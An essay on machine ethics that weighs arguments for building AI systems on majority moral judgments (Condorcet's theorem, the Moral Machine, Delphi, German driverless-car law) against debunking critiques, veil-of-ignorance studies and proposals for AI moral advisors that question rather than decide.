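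Humility seems a better reason for a machine to avoid presenting any disputed view as settled, including the majority's, than for it to adopt the majority's view. A chatbot can do this by setting out the considerations on each side. A car whose brakes have failed has to act, so the argument for following public agreement is stronger there, at least for choosing between options that several serious theories permit.

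### Evidence

1. Moral questions have right answers, and each person is more likely to be right than wrong.
2. People judge independently of one another.
3. Under these conditions, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right.
4. So a machine should follow the majority.

The claim about large groups is a theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. In the Condorcet jury theorem, an odd number n of voters choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each voter is right with probability p, and whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. The probability that the majority is right is then

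P(n) = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick the k voters who are right. If p is above one half, P(n) rises with every pair of voters added and approaches 1.

Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. With three voters, all are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 101 voters, it is right about 98% of the time. The Outline quotes researchers at Duke University who hope that a system built on many people's moral views might be morally better than any individual, and this calculation is the best support for that hope.

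Talat and colleagues reject the comparison between moral judgment and estimation. They mention a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the average guess was very close to the true weight. They argue that a moral question, unlike the weight of an ox, has no single answer that anyone can check. A moral realist would say that a question can have a right answer even if nobody can check it, but then nobody can show that people are right more than half the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time, so asking more people makes the majority less reliable.

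Shared upbringing is another problem because it breaks the condition of independence. Suppose everyone in the town learned the same lessons about what children owe their parents, and there is a 70% chance that these lessons favour the right answer on a given question. Each person has a 75% chance of being right if they do, and a 25% chance if they favour the wrong answer. A person's overall chance of being right is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6, as before, but people now tend to be wrong together. A majority of 101 will almost always choose the answer the lessons favour, so it is right about 70% of the time instead of 98%. A million people would do no better, because they would all have learned the same lessons.

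People's moral judgments do seem to influence one another. The Moral Machine's answers varied with culture, and Jaques, drawing on the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, notes that people's preferences depend on what others prefer. Agreement between societies with very different upbringings would be better evidence, since they are less likely to share a mistake. The preference for saving more lives was strong worldwide, so it has some support of this kind. But such evidence doesn't help a developer who wants to match one town's preferences, because a local survey leaves out the people whose judgments are most independent of the town's. Even societies far apart have also shared grave mistakes, such as slavery.

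### What answers to dilemmas can show

Anyone who accepts one of these arguments still needs data on what people want from a machine. Jaques doubts that crash dilemmas provide such data. She argues that an algorithm is a policy, and that a choice that looks acceptable in one crash may be terrible as a rule for every car. If all cars swerved away from children and towards the elderly, old people could no longer safely cross a supermarket car park. If cars left the road to avoid pedestrians, the pavement would become dangerous and everyone would have reason to walk in the road. If cars protected only those who crossed legally, the penalty for jaywalking would be death. People who thought about the whole policy might ask for guardrails and better crossings, or leave the remaining cases to chance, but the dilemmas offer none of these options.

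The car park example is somewhat unfair. Noothigattu and colleagues intended their system only as a last resort, and a slow car can usually brake. Jaques's point is stronger when it concerns small risks. A car's programming may barely change a pedestrian's risk on any one trip, but the difference shows up over millions of miles. Bonnefon and colleagues defend dilemmas as simplified models of this kind of risk. They imagine one car whose accidents kill two pedestrians for every passenger and another whose accidents kill seven. A dilemma, they argue, lets laypeople understand such a trade-off at once. Yet most people could also understand the two ratios. Jaques gives a good reason not to infer policies from single crashes, but researchers can respond by asking about such ratios directly.

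Some researchers also use dilemmas as benchmarks, which are sets of test cases for scoring machines. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects that a high score on a benchmark made from survey answers shows only that the machine answers like the average respondent. Philosophers design dilemmas to have no clear solution. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a discussion of abortion. In it, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Philosophers compare it with similar cases to try to work out why one harmful act seems permissible and another does not, and they don't treat the common answer as correct. LaCroix and Luccioni add that a manufacturer could advertise a car with a high score as more ethical than a competitor's, although the score measured only agreement with a survey.

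An anti-realist might reply that public acceptance is the only thing to measure. LaCroix agrees that survey data would then be the right tool, but says that researchers often present the results as facts about ethics. An accurate label, such as "agreement with visitors to one website", would answer much of this complaint. LaCroix and Luccioni go further and argue that no benchmark for ethics is possible. They say it would require moral facts, whose existence philosophers dispute, and that even if such facts exist, no set of test cases could cover all the rare and dangerous situations a machine might meet. But a driving test doesn't cover every situation either, and examiners still learn something from it. Their argument is a good reason not to certify a machine as ethical because of its score, but a weaker reason to think that no moral test could be informative.

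### When a description becomes a verdict

Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics. Talat and colleagues reply that a machine's verdict that an act is wrong is a claim about how people ought to behave, whatever its makers intended. They also find signs that Delphi's makers treated its answers as more than descriptions. Three of the makers judged a set of sample answers "approximately correct", including one that pregnant women shouldn't drink coffee, although medical opinion on this is divided. If the answers only described crowdworkers' moral views, their accuracy would depend on what crowdworkers think rather than on the three researchers' opinions.

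Talat and colleagues also worry about who is responsible for Delphi's verdicts. A crowdworker can defend or withdraw a judgment, but loses control of it once a model has combined it with many others. A user who disagrees with the resulting verdict then has nobody to argue with.

The Delphi team answered that they wanted to capture people's judgments from the bottom up, not to state moral truths. They acknowledged that these judgments came mainly from English-speaking cultures in the United States, and their website warned that the outputs should not be used as advice for humans. These points are relevant to whether the team behaved responsibly, but a warning elsewhere on the page doesn't change what the words "it's wrong" mean. Talat and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. The team could have met the objection by having Delphi report how many people disapproved of an act.

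### A machine that ranks lives by social standing

The Outline asked Procaccia whom the model trained on Moral Machine responses would kill. It would kill one person rather than two, a criminal rather than someone who is not a criminal, and a homeless person rather than someone with a home. The model was working as intended, because its designers built it to choose as the average visitor to the Moral Machine website would.

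Jaques blames the game for much of this. It gave users little more than a label, which invited them to choose by prejudice. The labels are also poor guides to anyone's value to society. Many homeless people are military veterans, some doctors are criminals, and a car could not tell either from a pedestrian's appearance.

A defender of tracking can agree with her and argue that the preferences were measured badly. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, when Bigman and Gray also let people choose to treat everyone equally, the share who wanted to save those of higher status dropped from 79.7% to 12.7%. A machine that tracked these answers would not target the homeless. For age, Paulo and colleagues report that 61.1% chose equal treatment, while 38.8% still preferred to save the young.

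The Moral Machine team replied with data from another part of their website, where visitors could correct the preferences inferred from their choices in the game. More than half a million did so, using sliders that also let them weight both sides equally. The strong preferences, including the one for sparing the young, stayed strong. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people may have been reluctant to contradict the choices they had just made.

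Even the preference for saving more lives may depend on which answers people are offered. Paulo and colleagues report that when Bigman and Gray's participants could also choose equal treatment, 81.6% still preferred to save more lives and 17.9% chose equality. Based on the supplementary data, Hölzer thinks these two figures are swapped. It is also unclear what participants meant by equal treatment. If they meant that the car should choose at random, the car would kill the larger group about half the time, yet hardly anyone says they want cars to save fewer people.

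Better measurement probably solves the problem of the homeless pedestrian, but only because most people, given an alternative, turned out not to want him singled out. Tracking public preferences would not protect him in a society that did want this. Talat and colleagues mention that most people in some parts of Europe hold prejudiced views of Roma, and an accurate survey there would record that prejudice.

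### A machine trained in a slave-holding society

Imagine a machine that gives moral advice in a society where most free people accept slavery. A slave owner asks whether he may sell a child away from its mother, and the machine answers that he may. A neighbour who has begun to doubt the practice asks the same question and gets the same answer.

The argument from acceptance fully supports this machine, because its users approve of its ethics. The argument from humility does not rule it out if the society's philosophers disagree about slavery. The argument from evidence is weaker here, since the free people learned their views from one another. Legitimacy gives the best reason to object, because these decisions affect enslaved people most and nobody consulted them. But if they were a minority, counting their votes would not be enough. They would also need rights that no majority could take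 away, and those rights need a basis other than tracking.

A defender might say that the machine should follow what this society would believe if it were better informed and less biased, a proposal that needs separate treatment. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, suggests building in some basic moral principles as guard rails. He argues that a machine that learns its morals only from data is right only if it is lucky with the data. He proposes a test in which developers train a machine on ordinary judgments and then on the same judgments reversed. Its judgments about conventions, such as what to wear to a meeting, should change, but it should still classify hitting people with a bat as wrong. A machine that only reproduces public judgments would fail, because it would follow the data both times. Olson concedes that the principles would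 also come from people, those who write them into the machine. In the slave-holding society, those people would probably have grown up with the same consensus as everyone else, so their principles might protect property in slaves.

Talat and colleagues also object that tracking freezes moral change. Societies abandoned slavery and became more accepting of gay people because some members dissented, and a machine that turns present judgments into verdicts leaves no room for dissent. Surveying people again every few years and updating the machine may solve this for cars, since people can argue about a car's rules without consulting it. But a machine advisor's answers could influence the next survey. Suppose one person in ten doubts that slavery is right, and many of these doubters ask the machine about it. If it tells them they are mistaken and some believe it, the next survey will find fewer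 doubters. "Freezes" may be too strong, because laws and schools also pass on majority views and moral change happens anyway. But a machine that answers every doubter with the majority's view could plausibly slow that change.

### The German rule and a limited use of preferences

In 2017 a German government commission published ethical guidelines for driverless cars. The Outline reports that they gave human lives priority over those of animals and forbade cars from basing decisions about people's safety on age, gender or disability. The guidelines would therefore have ruled out the model Procaccia helped build. Kirchmair's *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023) says the commission's report paved the way for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021. Under the Act, a car's accident-avoidance system must give the protection of human life the highest priority. If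 it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal features. Kirchmair also notes that the European Union followed with its own rules on automated vehicles in August 2022.

The commission wrote its guidelines before the Moral Machine results appeared in print, but the legislators could have read the results. They kept the ban although the preference for sparing the young was among the strongest in the data. The German rules match the public's preference for sparing humans over animals but override the measured preferences for sparing the young, women and the fit. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine researchers, regretted that citizens had no chance to voice their preferences to the commission, especially where the specialists disagreed. This is a fair criticism of the commission, but it has less force against the Act, because an elected parliament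 passed it.

Germans may also object to the ban less than the Moral Machine suggests, if they resemble the Americans who mostly chose equal treatment when Bigman and Gray offered it. Engineers can comply with little effort because, according to Hölzer, today's systems cannot reliably recognise a person's age, gender or social status. He adds that unequal treatment can arise unintentionally, because sensors have more trouble detecting small objects and so may miss children more often. A ban on weighing personal features does not settle how much of such inequality regulators should accept.

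Paulo and colleagues want regulators to keep using preference data, within limits. They argue that a majority's judgment should carry considerable weight unless it targets an identifiable minority. In their example, a population in which 70% are elderly votes that cars should spare the elderly. The ages are reversed in the Moral Machine, whose mostly young visitors preferred to spare the young. Older visitors shared this preference, so self-interest can't fully explain it, but the exception for minorities would still give regulators a reason for caution. That exception applies much less to the preference for saving more lives, because nobody knows in advance who will be in the smaller group. Paulo and colleagues consider the German law still ambiguous about dilemmas, so better surveys could be useful there.

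In a book published in 2025, Paulo and Kirchmair suggest that a policy has more support the better it fits both public preferences and established moral theories. Hölzer objects that they largely leave open how to weigh the two against each other. When the public wants a car to favour the young but the commitment to equal treatment forbids it, their formula does not determine the answer, and legislators have to decide which should take priority.

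## When a moral intuition should be doubted, and what stepping back involves

The woman who is deciding about a care home has felt since childhood that moving her father there would be a kind of abandonment. A friend might tell her that she thinks so only because of how her town raised her. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it uses the cause of a belief to argue that the belief is unjustified. In *Debunking arguments*, Korman (2019) finds the same inference in disputes about religion, mathematics, colour and free will.

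1. She has the intuition because her town taught it to her.
2. The town's teaching does not respond to moral truth, so it would have given her the intuition whether or not the intuition was true.
3. So the fact that she has the intuition is no evidence that moving her father would be wrong.

Even if this argument succeeds, moving him may still be wrong, and she may have other reasons to think so, but she can't count the feeling as a reason. The second premise is the one that needs defending, and the friend has offered nothing to support it.

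### Singer and Greene on the footbridge

The best-known debunking arguments in ethics concern the trolley problem. Most people would divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but most think it would be wrong to push a very large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path, even if that were the only way to save the five.

The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such cases. Singer (2005) reports in *Ethics and Intuitions* that brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people thought about "personal" harms such as pushing. The minority who approved of such harms took longer to answer. Greene attributes the verdict against pushing to a quick emotional reaction, and the verdict in favour of saving more lives to slower calculation.

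Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors lived in small groups, where violence meant hitting, pushing or strangling, and they evolved an immediate aversion to it. People have been able to kill by throwing a switch for only a century or two, too short a time for a similar aversion to evolve. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing is ancient or recent. He concludes that we should disregard the intuition against pushing, and that pushing the stranger would be right.

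Similarly, he suggests that people may hold their views on abortion, suicide and euthanasia because they grew up in a society that Christianity dominated for nearly 2,000 years. They may keep those views after they stop believing in the religion's authority.

Singer does not reject every intuition. He thinks the judgment that five deaths are worse than one has a rational basis, since evolution gave us no general love of humanity that could explain it. According to Roskies (2018), Greene also draws on the research to argue for consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, over deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best results.

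Some of the evidence has not held up well. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, reports that a reanalysis of Greene's data contradicted the finding about response times, though he thinks the brain scans still suggest that something like Greene's theory may be true. It is also doubtful that people who approve of pushing do so out of concern for everyone's good. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* reports a study in which people more willing to sacrifice one person for several were no more impartial on questions such as how much to give to charity. *On the Wrong Track* argues that the extra thought behind approving of the push probably has little to do with utilitarian reasoning.

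### Berker's and Kahane's objections

Berker's main objection would apply even if the brain research were flawless. Singer and Greene need to show that people's verdicts depend on something morally irrelevant, such as whether a killing happens at close quarters. A brain scan can't show what is morally relevant, so they must rely on a moral judgment. Once they have that judgment, they no longer need the scans, because a verdict that depends on an irrelevant feature is unreliable whether emotion or calculation produced it.

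Singer and Greene accept that they need a moral premise, and Roskies notes that Greene considers his self-evident. Berker agrees that it makes no moral difference whether someone kills with bare hands or from a distance, but he doubts that people are responding to this difference. In a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people are sitting on a giant turntable in a trolley's path. Pushing the turntable moves them out of the way but drives it into a bystander, who dies. This is also killing at close quarters, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. Until someone identifies the feature that people do respond to in the footbridge case, nobody can say whether it is morally irrelevant. Defenders of deontology can also argue that consequentialist intuitions leave out something important, such as the fact that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss.

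Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, objects that an evolutionary argument against selected intuitions is hard to combine with a more general one. If evolution discredits the intuition against pushing, it seems to discredit the belief that suffering is bad too. The philosopher Richard Joyce accepts this kind of conclusion and holds that all our moral judgments are unjustified. Singer wants to reject far fewer judgments, but Berker finds it hard to believe that evolution had no part in the intuitions Singer keeps. Singer's point about religion has the same difficulty, because Christianity also taught that every person matters equally, which is much like a principle Singer relies on.

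Kahane also points out that these arguments assume objective moral truths exist. If there are none, the town's teaching can't be criticized for failing to respond to them. An anti-realist who wants to question the woman's intuition therefore needs a different reason.

### Why being taught a belief does not discredit it

Many people learned that cruelty is wrong when a parent scolded them for pulling a cat's tail. This doesn't make the belief suspect, any more than learning multiplication at school makes arithmetic suspect. If a social origin were enough to discredit the woman's feeling about care homes, it would also discredit the belief that cruelty is wrong.

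She also shouldn't doubt an intuition just because she would have believed something else if she had grown up elsewhere. Someone raised in a society that enjoyed public torture might have seen little wrong with cruelty, and someone raised in the Middle Ages would not have believed in germs. Neither fact gives us a reason to change our minds about cruelty or germs.

Other facts about an intuition do give a reason to doubt it. It may change with the wording, for instance if the woman is horrified at "putting Dad in a home" but not at "finding him a place with nurses", though both describe the same building. It may depend on which of two cases she considered first. It may rest on a factual mistake. It may survive only from habit after she has rejected her only reason for it, as in Singer's example of people who have left the church. The people who taught it may have punished anyone who questioned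 it, so nobody had a chance to correct it.

A moral intuition may also suit the person who has it. Her brother, for example, may find it obvious that this kind of work falls to daughters. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, by Frank and colleagues, describes an experiment on driverless cars. Participants who imagined being the passenger were more willing to sacrifice a pedestrian than those who imagined being the pedestrian. But most people favoured sacrificing the passenger even when they imagined being the passenger, so self-interest influenced their judgments but did not determine them.

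Berker's point still applies, because anyone who uses these tests has to assume that wording, order or personal advantage should make no difference. But the woman probably agrees that the wording shouldn't matter, so she can find fault with her intuition by her own standards. She doesn't need a theory of moral truth for this, and the anti-realist can use the same tests. The tests don't always give a clear result. An intuition that suits her may still be correct, so she has a reason to examine it further before giving it up.

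### How to step back

Stepping back from an intuition means doing something that could reveal one of these faults before acting on the intuition. Waiting until tomorrow may help, but it doesn't count as stepping back. There are at least four ways to step back, and people can use them alone, with a friend or with prompting from a machine.

One way to step back is to reverse roles. The woman imagines being her father, then her brother or one of her children, and asks whether she would still accept her judgment in their place. This can reveal self-interest, but she still has to decide whose wishes should prevail. A judge who imagined being the thief on trial would want to be released, and that isn't a good reason to release the thief.

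Another way to step back is to change a feature that should be irrelevant and keep everything else the same. She might imagine a son in place of the daughter, with the same job and the same two children. If her verdict changes, she has to explain why or give up one of the verdicts. This works only with features she considers irrelevant. A neighbour who believes daughters have special duties will see nothing wrong with judging the two cases differently.

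She can also look for a principle behind her intuition and test it on a second case, as philosophers have done with the trolley problem. Some proposed that pushing the stranger is wrong because it uses him merely as a means to save the others, whereas diverting the trolley uses no one. But Singer describes a variation in which the side track loops back towards the five, and only the body of a large stranger lying on the loop stops the trolley from killing them. Diverting the trolley now uses him as a means too, yet most people approve. Either the principle or one of the judgments has to change, and the test doesn't show which.

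The woman might say that she owes her father care because he raised her. She could then consider a man whose father left when he was born and whose aunt raised him. If she thinks he owes care to his aunt and not to his father, her principle still holds, and she understands it better. If she thinks he owes care to his father anyway, gratitude for being raised cannot be the whole explanation.

Repeating this kind of test leads towards reflective equilibrium, which Singer thinks gives intuitions too much authority. A moral theory is supposed to tell us what to do, he argues, and it might be right even if it contradicted all our intuitions. He discusses a reply by the philosopher Norman Daniels, whose "wide" version of the method also considers arguments that some intuitions are unreliable. Singer has no objection to this version but thinks it is so flexible that it is nearly empty. That may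 be a problem for a theory of how ethics works, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether her reasons are coherent.

Finally, she can reason from behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance. She chooses a rule about who should look after ageing parents as if she did not know whether she would be the parent, the daughter, the son or a grandchild. Rawls introduced the idea to choose principles for a whole society, but psychologists have tested it on particular moral decisions.

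### The veil-of-ignorance experiments

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. Some participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the people in a dilemma, and said what they would want purely out of self-interest. They then answered an ordinary version of the dilemma, without imagining this.

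*Moral Decision Making* quotes a driverless-car dilemma in which the participant would have a one in ten chance of dying if the law required the car to swerve, and a nine in ten chance if it required the car to stay on course. Anyone who cares only about surviving will want the car to swerve, so answering behind the veil mostly means comparing the two probabilities. The more interesting result is what people said afterwards about the ordinary dilemma, where self-interest no longer gave them this reason to favour swerving.

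Huang and colleagues found that participants who had done the exercise were more likely to choose the option with the greater total benefit. This held in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy decision about driverless cars and a real choice between donating to a more effective charity and a less effective one. The researchers also report that the effect was not just due to participants sticking to their first answer, thinking about probabilities or taking another person's perspective in a general way.

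Other studies suggest that the veil can reduce self-serving bias. For *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people during the COVID-19 pandemic whether scarce ventilators should go to younger patients first. Older participants usually opposed this, but supported it when they reasoned as if they didn't know their own age. The first study had 414 participants, and a second with 1,276 gave the same result.

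The effect can also last after people learn their position. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* reports experiments in which participants chose between helping the worst-off and maximising the total benefit. Some later moved to a position where their chosen principle put them at a disadvantage. In three studies, their odds of keeping the principle were 8.6, 3.8 and 3.3 times as high if they had chosen it behind the veil. The first estimate is very imprecise, and a fourth study found no such difference.

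*Moral Decision Making* objects that Huang and colleagues' instructions encourage selfishness and give participants no chance to take everyone's perspective fully. It also objects that the instructions state the exact odds, because people who don't know the odds may prefer to avoid the worst outcome instead of maximising their chances. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* notes that people often take Rawls's veil to favour the worst-off, and that philosophers disagree about which medical policies people would choose behind it.

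Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, nevertheless interpret their results as further support for consequentialism. That conclusion seems too strong. The procedure favours the consequentialist answer from the start, because people who have an equal chance of being anyone and care only about surviving will choose whatever saves the most lives. It also leaves out facts that matter in other moral theories, such as whether the stranger on the footbridge agreed to be sacrificed. The experiments are good evidence that the exercise changes people's judgments and can counteract self-interest, but weaker evidence that the new judgments are better. A legislator who believes that the law must treat all ages equally could accept every finding about ventilators and still refuse to give priority to the young.

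### Do philosophers do better?

If reflection corrects faulty intuitions, professional philosophers should have fewer of them. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of hypothetical cases affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. They then designed a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, to give philosophers a better chance of avoiding this effect, and recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

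Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was to divert the boxcar towards a single person, and the other was either to push someone into its path or to drop him there by pulling a lever. Diverting the boxcar averaged 3.2 when rated first and 4.2 when rated second. Of the participants who rated diverting before pushing, 24% gave both the same rating, compared with 45% of those who rated pushing first.

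The philosophers' judgments shifted about as much as the non-philosophers'. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who gave both cases the same rating was 26% when the diverting case came first and 56% when it came second, but this group was too small to show that the order affected specialists more than other philosophers.

Wording also affected participants' choices. In one scenario, a disease threatened 800 people, and some participants chose between saving 200 for certain and taking a one in four chance of saving all 800. Others saw the same kind of choice described by how many would die. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the description mentioned deaths, compared with 32% when it mentioned lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

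Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long on the boxcar cases and were less likely to rate the two alike, so the instructions did affect their judgments. But order and wording influenced their answers as much as those of the other participants.

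These results cast serious doubt on the hope that knowledge and a little careful thought will correct intuitions. They are weaker evidence about the operations described above, because participants did not have to compare the two wordings and resolve the difference. After one disaster scenario, participants did see a similar one with the opposite wording, and their answers moved closer to an even split. That reduced the effect of wording, although some may simply have wanted to be consistent with their first answer.

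An order effect may also have a reasonable explanation. Someone who has just rejected pushing may notice a similarity that makes diverting look worse. Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open whether an explanation of this kind is correct. But if the order of the cases can change a philosopher's verdict, an advisor could probably change the woman's verdict by asking questions in a different order.

### In defence of intuition

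The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. As Singer describes the research, most people quickly said this was wrong and then looked for reasons. When the details of the story ruled out their reasons, many still called it wrong but said they couldn't explain why. Haidt concludes that moral reasoning usually comes after an intuition and serves to justify it.

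Singer treats this as a reason to trust intuitions less, but it is also a reason to be careful about reflection. If people mostly use reasoning to defend what they already think, an hour of questions may give the woman better excuses for her prejudice without reducing it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study gave this worry some support, because the order of the cases influenced which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards. The later study did not find this effect.

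An intuition isn't wrong just because people can't explain it, since they can follow a principle that they can't put into words, as they do with grammar. Emotions also aren't simply a source of error. Singer describes patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion who can still reason well but often break ordinary moral and social rules. Berker adds that many such patients make disastrous decisions in their own lives.

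The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a different objection, using the example of a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Suppose he saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations. Williams wrote that this man has "one thought too many", because his wife might have hoped that the first reason would be enough.

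A veil of ignorance hides this kind of reason. Behind it, the woman doesn't know that the old man who can't manage the stairs is her father, although this may be the most important fact. Her father might also be hurt to learn that she had treated his care as a puzzle about fair rules. But Williams's case is an emergency, whereas she has time to think. She can spend this week considering what daughters owe their fathers and still look after him next week simply because he is her father. So although Williams's objection gives her a good reason not to examine every act of love, it gives her less reason to avoid examining a custom that is exhausting her.

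### Aligning machines with selected intuitions

Some researchers still want to base machine ethics on intuitions, but only the more reliable ones. Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, define moral intuitions as moral judgments that people form automatically and hold with considerable confidence. They argue that these judgments are more stable than ordinary preferences and better represent people's values. They also cite evidence that people in many cultures approve of cooperative behaviour, such as returning favours and sharing fairly. They expect moral questions to encourage answers that take everyone's needs into account.

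Cecchini and colleagues' procedure has three stages. Researchers first collect intuitions in experiments designed to reduce bias, for instance by telling participants that a question's wording can influence their answers or by asking them to consider the opposite view. The researchers then look for reasons that support the intuitions and discuss them with other researchers. Discussion helps because people are better at finding faults in other people's arguments than in their own. Some conflicts will remain between unbiased intuitions that are each supported by good reasons. Cecchini and colleagues call these reasonable intuition conflicts and leave them to politics. One example is whether driverless technology should mainly serve public transport or private car owners.

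This is more demanding than copying survey results, but it has weaknesses. Confidence and stability don't show that an intuition is true, since a slave owner could be confident all his life that slavery was right. People can also cooperate closely within a group that mistreats outsiders. Cecchini and colleagues would filter out such prejudices by assuming a norm of equal human dignity. They admit that critics may find this circular, and reply that every method must assume some values. The reply is reasonable, but it means part of the moral judgment comes from the researchers rather than from the intuitions they collect.

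The methods for reducing bias may also work less well than Cecchini and colleagues hope. They cite a study in which drawing people's attention to wording reduced its influence on their views about climate change. But in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, inviting participants to consider other descriptions made no detectable difference. Even methods that work may reduce a participant's prejudice only during the experiment. A machine could then follow intuitions that its users don't share and have never examined. The woman might find that her own difficulty is a reasonable intuition conflict between her duty to her father and her duties to herself and her children. Cecchini and colleagues would leave such a conflict to public discussion and political decision, but a political decision won't settle where her father should live.

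## Machine designs meant to help people reflect

Philosophers proposed AI systems to improve people's moral judgment well before chatbots could hold a long conversation. Lara and Deckers sort these proposals into two groups. In exhaustive enhancement, the machine works out what is right and people follow its instructions. In auxiliary enhancement, the machine assists while a person makes the decision. Auxiliary designs vary widely in how much of the judgment they leave to the user. Some recommend an action, while others mainly ask questions.

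### Leaving the verdict to the machine

An exhaustive system would take in the facts of a situation, apply a conception of morality that its designers consider valid, and issue a decision. Lara and Deckers describe enforcing that decision through a brain implant that directs people's actions, or through a machine or political system that punishes anyone who disobeys. Supporters argue that a machine would judge impartially and consistently, without tiring. The philosopher Eric Dietrich went further in 2001, arguing that people should build morally better robots and then die out to make way for them.

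Few people want an exhaustive system implanted in them, but a person can come close to having one without an implant. Someone who does whatever a chatbot recommends already uses it as an exhaustive system.

Volkman and Gabriels object that we could check such a machine's answers only if we already knew the right ones. This isn't quite true, since a student can follow a proof she could never have found. But to check a machine's moral arguments this way, people would have to judge the arguments for themselves, and then the machine would be assisting them. Volkman and Gabriels also doubt that perfect consistency is always desirable. A machine that consistently applied the existing rules would presumably have told Rosa Parks to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in Alabama in 1955, because refusing was against the law.

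### An advisor that applies the user's own principles

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) observe in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* that people often fall short of their own standards because they lack time or information. Someone who wants to recycle a cup, for example, may not know what it is made of or where the contents of a particular bin end up. They propose an advisor, a piece of software that would gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best fits the moral principles the user supplies. It could also rank the other options by how well they fit.

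They compare this to an app that finds a cheap restaurant nearby. If the user adds animal welfare to the criteria, the app performs the same kind of search but gives moral advice. An American project had already built an app that finds restaurants serving vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised food.

Most people can't state their moral principles precisely enough for a computer, so the advisor could ask users what they consider right in various situations and work out rules from their answers. Users could also choose a version prepared by experts, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one. When a decision affects a partner or close friend, the advisor could take that person's principles into account too.

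Giubilini and Savulescu model the advisor on Firth's ideal observer, although, unlike Firth's observer, it would favour someone if the user told it to. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts, whereas the advisor collects only those that the user's principles make relevant. The advisor's verdicts are also conditional, in the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", so two users could get opposite advice about the same father without any error in the software. Giubilini and Savulescu reject moral relativism but regard such an advisor as a practical first step.

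### A questioner that leaves the verdict to the user

Lara and Deckers think this advisor still leaves the user too passive. Once she has chosen her principles, she only has to accept or reject the machine's recommendations, without needing to understand the reasons for them. If it stopped working, she might decide no better than she did before using it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes a similar point from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks it is easier to act as if one were more intelligent by using AI than to become more intelligent by using it.

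Their own Socratic assistant starts without any list of values and examines the solution that the user proposes. Lara and Deckers assign it six tasks:

- It compares the user's factual claims with scientific and other data.
- It points out when a word such as "guilt" or "person" has several meanings.
- It looks for fallacies and contradictions in the user's reasoning.
- It informs the user about the main positions in ethics and about common opinion.
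- It warns the user about conditions that impair judgment, such as hunger, noise or lack of sleep.
- It advises on how to carry out the decision.

To do all this, the assistant would need databases on science, language and logic, material from experts in ethics and argument, and sensors that monitor the user's body and surroundings. Its output would mostly be questions, such as why the user thinks something or whether a reason is her last one.

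Some of these ideas have precedents. Lara and Deckers describe a teaching program about Dax Cowart, a man who was severely burned in an accident and insisted on his right to stop treatment. The program showed interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. From time to time it asked the user whether the doctors should let him die, then presented information and perspectives that might change the user's mind. A later app from Santa Clara University asked users to assess an action by its effects on utility, rights, justice, the common good and virtue, and to rank these criteria by importance. It then calculated a score and advised them whether to reconsider. The app gave more of a verdict than the Cowart program, but users still made most of the judgments themselves.

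### The care-home case in both designs

The two exchanges below are invented. In each, the woman from the earlier example asks whether she may move her father into a care home.

Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor first asks a woman deciding how to care for her father what matters most to her. She ranks his safety first, his wishes second and her own health third. The advisor looks up inspection reports, the price of a night nurse and the risk of falls for a man in his condition. "Given your ranking, you ought to move him to the home on Mill Lane," it tells her. "Hiring a night nurse fits your principles almost as well. Carrying on alone fits them worst." She says this feels like abandoning him, and the advisor invites her to add a principle. She adds that families should look after their own and ranks it first, and the advisor now recommends that he stay with her.

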